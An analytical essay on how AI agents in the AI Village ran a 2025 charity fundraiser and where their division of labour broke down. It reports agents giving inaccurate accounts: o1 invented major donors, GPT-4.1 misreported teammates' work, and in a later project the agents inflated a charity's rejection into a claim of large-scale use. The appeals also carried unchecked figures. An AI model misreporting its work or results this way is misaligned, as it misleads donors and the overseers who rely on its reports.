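Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems not to have got past registration. According to its AI Digest profile, it reached an "I'm not a robot" checkbox, which websites use to keep out automated programs, and tried several times, recognizing each time that it couldn't complete the check. Tekofsky writes that the Claudes refused to tick such boxes. Both accounts could be true if the agent kept restarting the registration and stopped at the box every time. One viewer told it "That's your decision 3.5 Sonnet", apparently thinking that it could have ticked the box and was choosing not to.

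It is unclear how Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past the same point. Tekofsky wrote "Claudes", in the plural, which suggests that it also refused to tick a box somewhere, though perhaps on another site. JustGiving may never have shown it one, since many sites show these checks only to visitors whose behavior looks automated. It may also have ticked the box, or a person may have done it. The staff could step in when an agent was locked out. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that they kept the agents' Google passwords to themselves because the agents would have leaked them on the stream, and that logged-out agents had to ask the staff to log them back in. The published accounts don't mention a person completing any part of the JustGiving registration, but they don't rule it out.

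This makes it hard to judge the two models by their parallel attempts. Tekofsky writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried much the same things as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was simply worse at them, but luck may have mattered as much as ability if JustGiving showed the box to only one of them. The duplication was still useful, because the campaign might have started with nowhere to donate if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been the only agent to take the job.

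The short appeal on the JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* sets a target of $3,500 and describes this as "enough to potentially save one child's life", which confirms where the target came from. The page lists the fundraiser's name as Claude Sonnet but never mentions that Claude is an AI, so anyone who found it through a search would have seen an ordinary charity appeal. It also contains the inflated 24% figure for child mortality, which may have been copied from here into the closing appeal without a check against GiveWell.

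### A second page for European donors

By the middle of April the campaign had another JustGiving page, for Malaria Consortium. o1's last notes list the page's address with the label "EU donors". According to JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, the agents opened the page for supporters in the EU who could not give to the Helen Keller page because of "cross-border donation restrictions".

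It is less clear what the restrictions were. The charity's registration number on the Malaria page has nine digits, like a US tax number, whereas charity numbers in England and Wales have six or seven. The page may therefore have collected money for Malaria Consortium's American arm. If so, the problem with the Helen Keller page can't simply have been that the charity was American. The new page seems to have got around the restrictions, since three of the four gifts to Malaria Consortium listed in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes of 23 April were in European currencies. The gifts were £100, £20, €50 and $40.

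Nobody has recorded which agent opened the Malaria page. Both pages are in the name of Claude Sonnet, which could mean either Claude agent. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "the first" JustGiving campaign but names no one for the other. The two pages' addresses differ only in their final digit, 1 or 2, as one would expect if the same account had created both, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most likely candidate.

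The Malaria page's appeal is more open than the Helen Keller one because it introduces the fundraisers as a team of AI agents, but it is less careful about money. It attributes to GiveWell the same mistaken figure of $3,500 per life that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in its notes on 23 April. If the text dates from the page's opening, donors could read that figure at least a week before that date. The agents also promised that "100% of your donation" would go directly to the charity's life-saving work. But according to JustGiving's notices on the same page, charities pay a small fee for the service, Malaria Consortium had not approved the appeal, and it could spend the money however it liked, whatever the fundraiser had promised.

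Opening the Malaria page was still one of the agents' better decisions. The page brought in $502.26, about a quarter of the total, and if the restrictions were real, the campaign would have lost most of that money without it. The second page also doubled the combined target to $7,000, and someone had to add two totals to find out how much the campaign had raised.

### GPT-4o's cryptocurrency wallets

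GPT-4o tried to add a third way to donate, using cryptocurrency. According to its AI Digest profile, it spent days trying to set up Phantom, a wallet program for holding cryptocurrency. It got stuck on the "Create a PIN" screen and never managed to enter a PIN, though it tried again in several sessions. It then switched to MetaMask, a similar program, and reported installing it. There is no sign that it ever had a working wallet or received a donation through one.

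The failure probably did the campaign very little harm. The closing appeal listed more than 40 cryptocurrencies as ways to donate through a service called The Giving Block. If that option existed, the campaign didn't need its own wallet.

A working wallet might have been a liability, because GPT-4o would have held the money itself and then had to get it to a charity. Such wallets also show a secret recovery phrase during setup, and anyone who has the phrase can take the money. Viewers could have seen the phrase because GPT-4o's screen was on a public stream, and the staff withheld the Google passwords for the same reason. When the AI Village newsletter introduced the project, giving the agents access to money was still only an idea for later.

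### Who counted the donations

Tekofsky includes tracking the total among the things the agents did together, but also lists "duplication of work on fundraiser tracking" among the stumbles. The agents' profiles suggest how this happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made what its profile calls "Donor Tracking Systems" by about 9 April. o3 joined a week later and set up "the donation tracker spreadsheet", according to its AI Digest profile. GPT-4o checked the totals on JustGiving until it left, and GPT-4.1 later updated spreadsheets and copied out donors' comments. Models wrote the profiles, so the details may be wrong, but they agree with Tekofsky that several agents did the same job. Perhaps o3 started a new spreadsheet because it couldn't open the old one.

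The agents had little to track. Twenty-six supporters gave in 38 days, fewer than one a day, and both JustGiving pages showed their totals publicly. In a few minutes a day, one agent could have added the two totals, kept a list of donors to thank, and posted the result in the chat.

Agents kept their own figures in their notes, and these differed. GPT-4o's last notes, from about 14 April, list $355 raised toward a goal of $3,500 for the two charities together. o1's last notes, from a day or so later, list $400 toward a goal of $7,000. A donation or two could explain the different totals, but not the different goals. GPT-4o had apparently recorded the new charity but not its separate target.

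Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the totals more than any other agent on record, but its notes of 23 April are inconsistent. The combined total is about $26 less than the sum of the two pages, which is close to the value of a £20 gift to Malaria Consortium, about $26.50 that week. That gift is at the top of the notes' list for Malaria Consortium, where the newest donation would be expected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet most likely updated the Malaria Consortium figure when the gift came in and forgot to update the combined total. This would also explain why the notes give Malaria Consortium three supporters in one place and four in another. Four is almost certainly right, because the four listed gifts come to roughly $255 at that week's exchange rates, close to the $253.17 on the page.

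If this is correct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the arithmetic correctly but used outdated notes. Checking JustGiving more would not have helped, because the error was in the agent's copy of the figures. A spreadsheet with a formula for the total would have prevented the error, and the agents had at least one spreadsheet. It is unclear whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could open it or ever looked at it.

The final figures are much more certain. The closing appeal reported $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for Malaria Consortium. JustGiving shows $1,481.00 and $502.26, all given online, so the exact total is $1,983.26, slightly below the usual figure of $1,984. Neither page closed at $232, the figure that misled the agents in the 2026 fundraiser, so its source is unknown.

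### How the total grew

| Date in 2025 | Combined total | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 April | $300 | AI Village newsletter |
| About 14 April | $355 | GPT-4o's notes |
| About 15 April | $400 | o1's notes |
| 23 April | $1,678, or $1,704 if one adds the two pages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes |
| 9 May | $1,984 | Closing appeal |

On these figures, the campaign raised about 64% of its money in the eight days from 15 to 23 April and 15% in the 16 days after that. With the corrected total for 23 April, the shares are 66% and 14%. The campaign raised roughly $17 a day in the week before 15 April, about $160 a day from 15 to 23 April, and about $17 a day afterward.

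The dates are less certain than the sums. The $400 comes from notes that o1 had just condensed from older ones, and o1 may have copied the figure without checking it. If so, the jump began before 15 April and took longer than eight days. It must still have happened in the roughly two weeks between the newsletter's report of $300 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's last notes.

Most of the new money went to Helen Keller International. Its page gained at least $1,051 between 15 and 23 April, about four-fifths of the increase, even if the whole $400 was already there on 15 April. The Malaria page let Europeans give, but it had raised only $253 in total by 23 April, so it can't have caused the jump. After 23 April, nearly nine-tenths of the money came through the Malaria page, which gained five supporters and about $249, while the Helen Keller page gained one supporter and $30.

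Tekofsky gives no explanation for the jump, and there is none in the agents' surviving notes. The agents' question-and-answer session on Twitter on 14 April, just before the jump, may have brought in some donors. A viewer had offered to match donations, but o1 recorded a limit of $60, far too little to account for the increase. The arrival of GPT-4.1 on 15 April and o3 on 16 April probably doesn't explain it either, since both were still there when donations fell back to $17 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left just as donations fell, but its departure is unlikely to have driven donors away, because it had spent its last sessions checking totals and sharing links.

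A few large gifts would fit the numbers well. The Helen Keller page had 16 supporters by 23 April, and at least one of them must have given before the jump. At most 15 people therefore gave the additional $1,051 or more, an average of at least $70 each, compared with about $50 for the later gifts to Malaria Consortium. A single $500 gift could account for nearly half of the increase. According to Tekofsky, people watching the Village gave most of the money, so the jump may have had more to do with who was watching that week than with anything the agents did differently. A dated list of donations would show whether a few people or many were behind the jump, and the chat from those days might show what prompted them to give.

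## Who did the outreach?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the outreach that reached anyone. The agents had meant to split the work by social media platform, which is the fundraiser's clearest case of a division of labor planned in advance. By mid-April, only the Twitter account was still in use. The other agents helped with single events, made material for someone else to post, or spent days on messages they never managed to send.

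### How the agents split the platforms

Tekofsky describes the agents' plan as "divide and conquer" and calls o1 the Village's Reddit ambassador. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had Twitter. It had set up an account there on the first day, so the plan may only have confirmed what it was already doing. Tekofsky doesn't name a platform for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. They may each have had one, since Tekofsky's remark that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept up a working campaign suggests that others had at least started.

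| Agent | Platform in the split | Outreach on record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Twitter | Tweets, question-and-answer session, press release, forum post |
| o1 | Reddit | Reddit comments, attempts to email the press release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None recorded | Answers for the Twitter session, press release draft |
| GPT-4o | None recorded | Slides and monitoring for the Twitter session, attempts to use Reddit |
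| o3 | None recorded | Images, probably some email in May |
| GPT-4.1 | None recorded | A Twitter account that it never finished creating |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None recorded | A social media banner, shared through LimeWire |

The agents sometimes tried to work outside their own platforms. o1 tried to log in to Twitter, and GPT-4o tried for days to get onto Reddit. The agents that joined later didn't fill the gaps in outreach. o3 replaced o1 but worked on images instead, and no agent is known to have tried Reddit again after o1 left. GPT-4.1 chose Twitter, the one platform where another agent was already doing well.

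### Twitter

By 23 April the Twitter account had 177 followers, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes in its AI Digest profile. That is about eight new followers a day over three weeks. Tekofsky later put the number in the hundreds but gave no date, so the account may have kept growing during the fundraiser or after it.

It is hard to tell how much money the account brought in. AI Digest's timeline attributes the donations to "creative Twitter campaigns and direct outreach", but this is a model's summary and gives no figures. Only 20 people had donated by 23 April, so at most about one in nine of the account's followers had given anything. Many followers had probably found the account through the Village. Readers of the AI Village newsletter learned about it a week after the launch, and people watching the stream could see Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the tweets. If most donors were viewers,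 as Tekofsky believes, Twitter may have mainly reminded them of the campaign.

In the 2026 fundraiser, a newer and more capable model, GPT-5.4, ran the Twitter campaign and got barely 10 followers. Tekofsky thinks Claude Sonnet models do well on social media and GPT models do badly, and counts o1's trouble on Reddit as part of this pattern. The Twitter comparison is weak evidence for it because, by Tekofsky's own account, people were less interested in following the agents in 2026 and could no longer talk to them in the chat. A new account run by any company's model would have struggled under those conditions. o1's trouble on Reddit is also weak evidence, since Reddit removed it for being a bot rather than for the quality of its posts.

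### Reddit

o1's plan for Reddit was sensible. Reddit users earn points, called karma, when others vote for their posts and comments, and many of its forums turn away newcomers who have too few. Tekofsky explains that o1 meant to collect karma by commenting, then use it to post about the fundraiser in relevant forums.

According to its AI Digest profile, o1 needed five attempts to post one comment on a Reddit thread that compared it favorably with o3-mini, another OpenAI model. The comment began "I am o1—thank you for the shoutout!" and offered to answer questions. The profile also mentions comments that only o1 could see, which it treats as failures to post. o1 may have misread its screen, but Reddit sometimes hides a suspected spam account's comments from everyone except the account's owner, so the site may have been filtering o1 before it suspended the account.

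Reddit suspended o1 before it had posted any appeal. We don't know why, though an account that introduces itself as a language model is easy to identify as a bot. If o1 had hidden what it was, it might have lasted longer, but it would have been deceiving the people it was asking for money. Even without the suspension, o1 would have needed to write many more comments, and it was active for only 30 hours during the fundraiser.

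GPT-4o got less far. Its AI Digest profile describes attempts on several days to log in to Reddit and post humorous comments, but a network security block stopped it every time. Reddit blocks connections that look automated, so GPT-4o's clumsiness with a mouse probably had little to do with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed a Village help address about both the block and o1's suspension. It had to restart a couple of times because it had put text in the wrong fields, and there is no record of a reply.

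The agents adjusted, and several worked on Twitter instead of each taking a separate platform. GPT-4o wrote in its notes around 14 April that the team was concentrating on platforms like Twitter because of technical problems with Reddit. It added that the agents had looked at Soyjak, a site for crude internet memes, and found it "unsuitable for our professional campaigns".

Agents could not rely on access to Twitter either. According to AI Digest's timeline, Twitter suspended Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, between later Village goals, after it accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's account had no recorded suspension during the fundraiser, but one account is too few to show whether this was due to the agent's care or to luck.

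### The question-and-answer session

The agents' best joint outreach was the Twitter question-and-answer session on 14 April. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hosted it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped with the written answers, and GPT-4o helped with the slides. The times in GPT-4o's AI Digest session log appear to be in UTC. If so, GPT-4o worked on the event between about 11:30am and just after noon in California.

It is unclear how much GPT-4o contributed on the day. The log lists a session for checking unanswered questions, but session titles record only what an agent set out to do. Twitter shows few replies to people who aren't logged in, and it is unclear whether GPT-4o had an account it could use. It may have read the questions and passed them on to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or it may have spent half an hour on a page that showed very few of them.

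Nobody has published a count of questions or participants, so the event's reception is mostly unknown. The title about unanswered questions suggests that some people took part, or that GPT-4o thought they had. Even so, this was a better use of several agents than most of what they tried, because the preparation could be split into largely independent parts and the event's fixed time forced each agent to stop preparing.

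### The press release

Three agents worked on the press release, which had no fixed time, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet is credited with sending it. The agent o1 spent most of its effort on Gmail.

According to its AI Digest profile, o1 tried for six days to send one email with the release attached as a PDF. It would enter the wrong recipient, then correct that and lose the subject line. On other attempts it attached the wrong type of file or opened the window for inserting photos instead of the one for attaching files. In an email to *Blick*, a Swiss newspaper, it entered the right address, a subject line and the text of the release, but Gmail kept adding the subject to the list of recipients, and o1 ended the session without sending anything.

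When o1 tried to email *Blick*, it didn't strictly need to attach the PDF, because it had already pasted the text into the email. Leaving out the attachment would have removed one of the steps it kept failing at, but would not have fixed the trouble with the address field.

o1 may have got one email out in the end. On 15 April it checked whether a message to a local news address had come back undelivered, then looked for more outlets, so it probably believed it had already contacted at least one. But the address was so generic that o1 may have made it up, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it tried to thank donors. If so, the one email that o1 seems to have sent went to nobody who could print the story.

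Claude 3.5 Sonnet was meanwhile working on the press release. From around 14 April, it repeatedly reported that it had just finished a draft "focusing on our unique position as AI agents", according to its AI Digest profile. It noticed the repetition and wrote that it was talking about the press release "rather than taking concrete action". It responded with another session to refine and format the text. The profile describes it as still trying to format the release in its last days, although its final five sessions, all on 23 April, were about donations and the JustGiving pages.

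These two agents might have done better if they had swapped jobs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble with Gmail's fields too, but it eventually sent its email about Reddit. o1 had no comparable difficulty with writing. Each agent kept the job it started with, and nothing suggests that they considered swapping.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did send out a press release, which Tekofsky lists among its achievements, but the recap doesn't give the date or recipients. In its last notes, from about 15 April, o1 wrote as if a press release had already been distributed. If o1 meant Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept formatting for days after the text had gone out. If o1 meant its own email, it recorded a doubtful success as certain, and any agent that relied on the notes would have thought the job was finished.

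#### One release or several?

The agents probably wrote one press release in at least two versions. o1 left on 16 April after six days of attempts, so it must have had something to attach by about 10 April, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drafting loop began around 14 April. Either an earlier version existed, perhaps also by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the agents were working on separate texts.

The case for entirely separate releases is weaker. o1 called it "our press release", and both o1, in its subject line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its draft, wrote that AI agents were running the campaign. The dates also come from machine-written life stories, and an error of a few days in "around Day 13" would remove the problem. The text that the three agents used would settle the question, but nobody has published any of it.

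The agents had no agreed final version of the press release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the draft was complete, then said it needed formatting, so its teammates couldn't tell from the chat when it was ready to use. One message with a working link and the word "final" would have been enough. The release also seems to have had no effect, since no account of the fundraiser mentions a newspaper or website that covered the campaign because of it.

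#### Email in the last week

o3 seems to have taken over at least some of the email by 5 May, when GPT-4.1 kept reporting that o3 had locked the Gmail drafts. GPT-4.1's AI Digest profile doesn't describe what the drafts contained, so they may have been appeals to the press, letters to possible donors or something else.

GPT-4.1 may also have been wrong about what it was looking at. The agents didn't realize until the next day that they were using separate computers. If they also had separate mailboxes, GPT-4.1 could have been leaving its own drafts alone for an agent that couldn't open them. A shared mailbox would explain the reports better, and the published accounts don't rule one out.

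### The forum posts

The Effective Altruism Forum should have been a good place to raise money because its readers are interested in effective giving. The agents apparently used it twice, for GPT-4o's donor rewards in April and for the closing appeal on 9 May. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with one forum post and mentions no other. The April post may have been a draft that was never published, or Tekofsky may have thought only one of the two worth listing.

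The closing appeal did badly. Its title begins *FINAL HOURS*, and it gave readers less than a day to respond. At the end of May it still had no upvotes. A reply advised against donating through JustGiving, citing a news report about the site. The appeal doesn't seem to have raised any money either, because the totals on the two JustGiving pages are still within a dollar of those it listed.

The appeal never mentioned that AI agents were running the campaign, which was a more basic weakness than its factual errors. Forum readers could already give to either charity directly, and the agents were the only unusual thing about this fundraiser. The press release had made the agents its main point. Perhaps the writer of the appeal assumed that readers knew, or that a plain charity appeal would look more respectable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on the same forum during the 2026 fundraiser, it introduced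 itself as one of a group of AI agents before it explained the cause.

More division of labor might have helped here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had spent days on a text about what made the campaign different, but by 9 May it had been gone for two weeks. The agent that wrote the appeal may never have seen that draft, or may have forgotten it.

### o3's images

According to Tekofsky, o3 specialized mostly in making images for the campaign. It used Canva (an online design program) and ChatGPT, which can produce pictures from a description. Tekofsky also mentions other agents making memes for one another's accounts.

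Having one agent make images for others to post is a reasonable way to divide the work, because one agent can stay logged in to Twitter while another learns a design program, but it requires moving files between computers. Tekofsky writes that o3 eventually shared its images, after some trouble, but doesn't say which ones Claude 3.7 Sonnet posted. The agents couldn't use Reddit, so Twitter was the only social media account where the images could have been of much use. Donations were low for most of o3's time on the fundraiser, so the images helped little, if at all.

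Tekofsky calls o3 "The Artist", but o3's AI Digest profile describes it as an "infrastructure custodian" that had built the team's tools "from the very start". The profile doesn't mention any images for the fundraiser. Both descriptions might be accurate for different periods, since Tekofsky wrote only about the fundraiser and the profile covers more than seven months.

Tekofsky's description fits April and May better. The profile's evidence for o3's early role is a list that includes the donation tracker, online forms, website hosting and automated software builds. Only the donation tracker clearly belongs to the fundraiser. In AI Digest's timeline, the agents put websites online in October, when each had the goal of building one. The model that wrote the profile seems to have described o3's early role based on what o3 did for most of its stay.

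The nickname "The Artist" leaves out some of what o3 did. During the fundraiser, o3 also set up the tracker, probably dealt with some email, and asked more of its teammates than any other agent did. In a questionnaire dated 5 September, which it filled in on its own, o3 named "generative art tools" as the kind of work that excited it. That fits the images, but the phrase refers to building tools as much as to making pictures, and a model's account of its own tastes is weak evidence of why it chose a job months earlier. o3 made both the images and the tracker for its teammates to use, and it depended on them to open the files.

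## Where did the division of labor break down?

Most breakdowns happened when one agent needed something from another, such as a file, an answer or an accurate report. An agent that failed at its own task usually wasted only its own time, but a document that nobody else could open or a false statement in the chat could waste everyone's. Better mouse control would have prevented some of these failures, but probably fewer than half of the types.

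### Files that teammates could not open

Every agent kept having trouble sharing files, according to Tekofsky. A Google document is private until its owner adds the readers' email addresses or opens it to anyone with the link. Claude 3.5 Sonnet typed the addresses into the message box, started again, and got stuck in pop-up windows. It eventually succeeded after Miller told it to "just add the email addresses, nothing else", according to AI Digest's profile of the agent.

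Replacing the models made sharing harder. The agents had separate Google accounts, so a new agent probably couldn't open files shared only with its predecessor. GPT-4.1 arrived on 15 April, and the same day o1 opened a session to fix its access to Google Drive. In the log on AI Digest's o1 profile, the next session starts 33 minutes later, so the repair may have taken more than a quarter of that two-hour day, o1's last full day in the Village.

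GPT-4.1 later tried one broken link about 40 times over several days and logged each failure, according to AI Digest. Nobody else could open the link either, so the fault was almost certainly in the link itself or in the file's settings. The agent that had shared the link needed to fix the problem, and messaging that agent would have been more useful than retrying.

Sometime between 24 April and 9 May, Gemini 2.5 Pro got around the problem by uploading a social media banner to LimeWire, a file-sharing website, and giving the other agents the link. Tekofsky calls this Gemini's greatest achievement in the fundraiser. It probably worked because anyone with the link could download the banner, so nobody had to set permissions for each account.

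The workaround worked for finished pictures but not for a spreadsheet that several agents wanted to edit, and the earlier problem returned the day after the fundraiser closed. AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal* describes three agents spending nearly an hour of Day 39 on a link to a spreadsheet that o3 had published. They reported the same "file not found" error about 30 times. By the calendar, Day 39 was Saturday 10 May, which would explain the word "unsupervised" in the title and why the help desk never answered o3's messages. The Village ran for only four hours that weekend.

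On the day after the campaign, neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor GPT-4.1 could use the spreadsheet meant to record donations, though they may have had access earlier and lost it. The agents thought that Google's publishing feature was broken, but o3 fixed the problem by manually adding the two as editors. Months later, o3 named this kind of mistake as its main weakness, saying in AI Digest's profile that it tends to "over-diagnose 'external bugs'" when its own approach might be at fault.

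Gemini was still locked out of Google Drive that weekend, so it wrote its part of the final campaign report in the chat, and the other agents copied it into the report. The chat had been available since 2 April and needed no permissions, so the agents could have avoided the problem for any text-only work by pasting it there.

### Absent agents and dropped tasks

GPT-4o first paused itself for a few seconds, then for a minute. On about 8 April it paused itself for 12 hours as soon as the Village went live, according to the AI Village newsletter. It must have missed that day's whole session unless somebody woke it. The staff never found out why. On the first day it had obeyed an instruction to stop using its computer, and a leftover note about that might have kept it idle, but this is a guess.

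GPT-4o lost more than a third of its working time to the pauses. It was active for 18 hours, according to AI Digest, but at o1's pace it would have worked for about 28.

The other agents seem to have lost very little from GPT-4o's absence. AI Digest counted no requests from other agents to GPT-4o, so probably nobody was waiting for it. An absence does more harm when other work depends on the missing agent. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had paused itself on 14 April, for example, the Twitter question-and-answer session would have had no host.

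GPT-4.1 stayed active but abandoned tasks. Tekofsky gives the example of a Twitter account that it set out to create, some time after joining on 15 April, and then abandoned. This also did the campaign little harm, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already tweeting. An abandoned task does more harm when no other agent is doing it, because the first agent's announcement makes the job look covered.

GPT-4.1 left undone five tasks it had agreed to do at other agents' request. Other agents did much the same over longer stays.

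| Agent | Period covered | Requests received | Followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April to May 2025 | 24 | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 to February 2026 | 116 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From September 2025 | 93 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | From April 2025 | 450 | 88% |

The figures come from the agents' profiles, including AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. If GPT-4.1 had matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, it would have finished only one or two more tasks. The later requests may also have been harder, so the table can't show whether agents became more reliable. Tekofsky's low opinion of GPT-4.1 may rest more on the tasks the model chose for itself, which these counts exclude.

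### Waiting for each other

o1's wait for the two Claudes' research on Zeffy and the wording of appeals probably cost little. Donors already had a JustGiving page, so the campaign could manage without Zeffy. The better wording might have been useful, and o1 could have started on it with whatever the Claudes had found so far.

The worst case of waiting was on Day 34 (5 May), when GPT-4.1 spent half an hour sending 40 near-identical messages about the drafts that o3 had marked as "LOCKED". AI Digest writes that a message appeared every 10 to 15 seconds, but 40 messages at that rate would take ten minutes at most, so they probably came in bursts. They took up to a quarter of GPT-4.1's day, with four days of the fundraiser left, and all three teammates received every message.

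The agents' scaffold helps to explain the repetition. Its loop keeps running when an agent decides to wait, so the agent gets a new prompt a few seconds later, and another message saying it is waiting counts as an action. The pause function would have ended this, but GPT-4.1 wrote that it was "pausing all review and audit actions" without calling it, and went on posting. GPT-4o, by contrast, had used the function far too much.

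Gmail has no way for one user to lock a draft against another, so "LOCKED" must have been a label that the agents agreed to respect. Such a label works if the agent that set it remembers to remove it and the other agents have something else to do in the meantime. Neither seems to have been true here. If o3 was expecting a review before it sent the drafts, the two agents were waiting for each other.

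The agents probably had separate mailboxes, because GPT-4o was already sharing a document with its teammates on 2 April by entering a different address for each. If so, GPT-4.1 was watching its own drafts folder, and its reports about o3's control of the drafts had no basis.

### False reports

Three agents gave false information. GPT-4.1 reported incorrectly on its teammates' work, o1 invented major donors before it left on 16 April, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an address for its thank-you email. None of these incidents has a published date.

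GPT-4.1's reports had the most potential to disrupt the division of labor because they were about who had done what. A false report could lead another agent to skip unfinished work or repeat finished work. AI Digest has not published an example, so we don't know whether either happened. Researchers could check each report against the screenshots in the dataset that AI Village offers them.

o1's donors don't seem to have misled its teammates. The claim was in the group chat, where all of them could read it, and an agent that believed it might have seen less need to look for small donations. But the notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left behind show no trace of a family foundation or of three philanthropists.

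Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost some time to the invented address because it treated the failed email as a technical fault until a person corrected it. Tekofsky observes that no amount of debugging would have solved this. Viewers were better placed to notice the mistake than the agents working with it, because viewers could watch all four screens, while the other agents had only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own account of what it was doing.

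A false report can do much more harm once the group has adopted it, as happened in later goals. Kozobarich describes a project on global poverty in which the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to nonprofits. Heifer International, a charity, sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as a sign of interest, put it in their notes for use in all future outreach, and eventually told people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. In another case, the agents spent a day searching for a document that had never existed, and when people told them so, they concluded that the people were wrong.

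### One computer or four?

On Day 35 (6 May), the agents discovered that each had its own computer. They had believed for almost five weeks that they all shared one, and they had only three days of fundraising left.

The belief that everyone shares a machine could disrupt any handover. An agent that holds it has no reason to send teammates a file, since it expects them to find the file where it was saved. It may also think it has to avoid a program that another agent is using. GPT-4.1's forty messages about the drafts came one day before the discovery, and the two may be connected.

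The staff may share the blame. Binksmith writes that the staff sometimes have to step in because they forgot to explain part of the setup in the agents' standing instructions. The instructions from April 2025 are not public, so it is unclear whether they explained that each agent had its own machine. If they did, all four agents overlooked or misunderstood the explanation. If they didn't, the agents had to work it out from ambiguous evidence, because a missing file looks much the same whether a teammate deleted it or saved it elsewhere.

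The discovery doesn't seem to have changed much. The agents probably wrote their LibreOffice files, which no teammate could open, later, because AI Digest's *Holiday* mentions trouble with LibreOffice between 12 and 15 May. Claude Sonnet 4.5 joined on 30 September and had to discover for itself that each agent has its own computer, according to AI Digest. Three of the four agents that had found this out in May were still in the Village, so either none of them told Sonnet 4.5 or telling it wasn't enough.

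### What working clicks would have fixed

Some of these were failures of computer use, in which an agent had chosen an action but couldn't get the program to carry it out. Others were coordination failures that would have remained even if every click and form entry had worked.

| Breakdown | Example | Date in 2025 | If every click had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared files | GPT-4.1's access to Google Drive | 15 April | Much rarer, but new agents would still have needed permission |
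| Absence | GPT-4o's 12-hour pause | About 8 April | No change |
| Dropped task | GPT-4.1's Twitter account | 15 April or later | Possibly solved |
| Waiting | GPT-4.1 and the locked drafts | 5 May | No change |
| False report | o1's invented donors | By 16 April | No change |
| False picture of the setting | One shared computer | Until 6 May | No change |

Difficulty using software doesn't explain GPT-4o's pauses, since it operated the pause function perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also handled Gmail well enough to write its thank-you email, but had no address to send it to. It is less clear why GPT-4.1 abandoned the Twitter account. Opening one involves forms and checks against bots, so GPT-4.1 may have given up because it got stuck, or it may have moved on to something else.

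The table counts types of failure, and a count of hours lost would probably look different. o1 spent six days trying to attach a press release to an email, far longer than GPT-4.1 spent on the locked drafts. Tekofsky writes that one could spend hours watching the agents try and fail to press buttons. Reliable clicking might well have saved more time than perfect coordination, though the agents would then have had more finished work to hand over and more chances to make mistakes doing so.

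AI Digest could have tested this by giving the 2025 agents a text-only way to use the web. A reader suggested it in the comments on *Season recap of the village* on the forum LessWrong. The staff replied that text-based browsers would cut the agents off from many sites and be harder for viewers to follow.

The agents later moved gradually from clicking to typing commands, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a profile of an agent that studied 17 months of the Village's logs, but handovers continued to fail. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet retired in February 2026, it had to pass a game project on to a newer agent, GPT-5.2, but the code was in a private repository and the archive wasn't properly uploaded. AI Digest reports that GPT-5.2 had to ask for access repeatedly. The agents had the same problem with Google Drive in April 2025.

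Clear roles did not prevent confusion either. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was assigned to merge other agents' changes on a joint project when somebody authorized it. It merged changes that nobody had assigned to it, and once acted on a "GO" meant for another agent. AI Digest adds that the project's GPT-6 Astra agent several times ordered it to stop.

False reports may be the exception. Claude Fable 5.1 and a second agent independently compared a sample of agents' statements about their work with the logs. Their ratings agreed well, and they found no statement that the logs contradicted, but the profile doesn't give the sample size. Agents may now make fewer honest mistakes about what they did because typed commands return text, which a model can read more reliably than a screenshot. However, AI Digest reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro invented quotations in November 2026, and its profile of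 Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes that agent relying on false notes in its memory the same year.

### How the failures compare with other agent teams

Two weeks before the fundraiser began, Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues published *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), an early attempt to classify such failures. They studied records of agent teams doing tasks such as programming and mathematics, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor design of the system or its instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

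Much of the fundraiser fits the paper's categories of failure. GPT-4.1's messages on 5 May are an example of step repetition. It also announced that it was pausing and then sent more messages, a mismatch between reasoning and action. o1 waited for the Claudes when it could have asked how far the research had got, which resembles the failure to ask for clarification. Nobody checked the cost per life in the closing appeal, a failure that belongs in the paper's third group.

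The classification fits the Village badly in two ways. It includes agents that disobey their assigned role, but nobody had assigned roles there, so an agent could neglect a job without disobeying anyone. It also has no obvious place for file permissions, separate logins or the agents' belief that they shared a computer. The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied mostly worked inside one program, which passed each agent's output to the next. The Village's agents had to pass work to each other using tools made for people, and they lost much of their time doing so.

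### Do newer agents read what others leave for them?

Agents mostly don't use the records they keep, according to observers in 2026. Kozobarich found that they "create exhaustive records but fail to return to them". They write guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and they write down lessons that they later have to learn again. They can now search the Village's whole history, but rarely do. Binksmith reports that they often don't read their email either. The unused Google Docs of 2025 therefore weren't just a weakness of early models.

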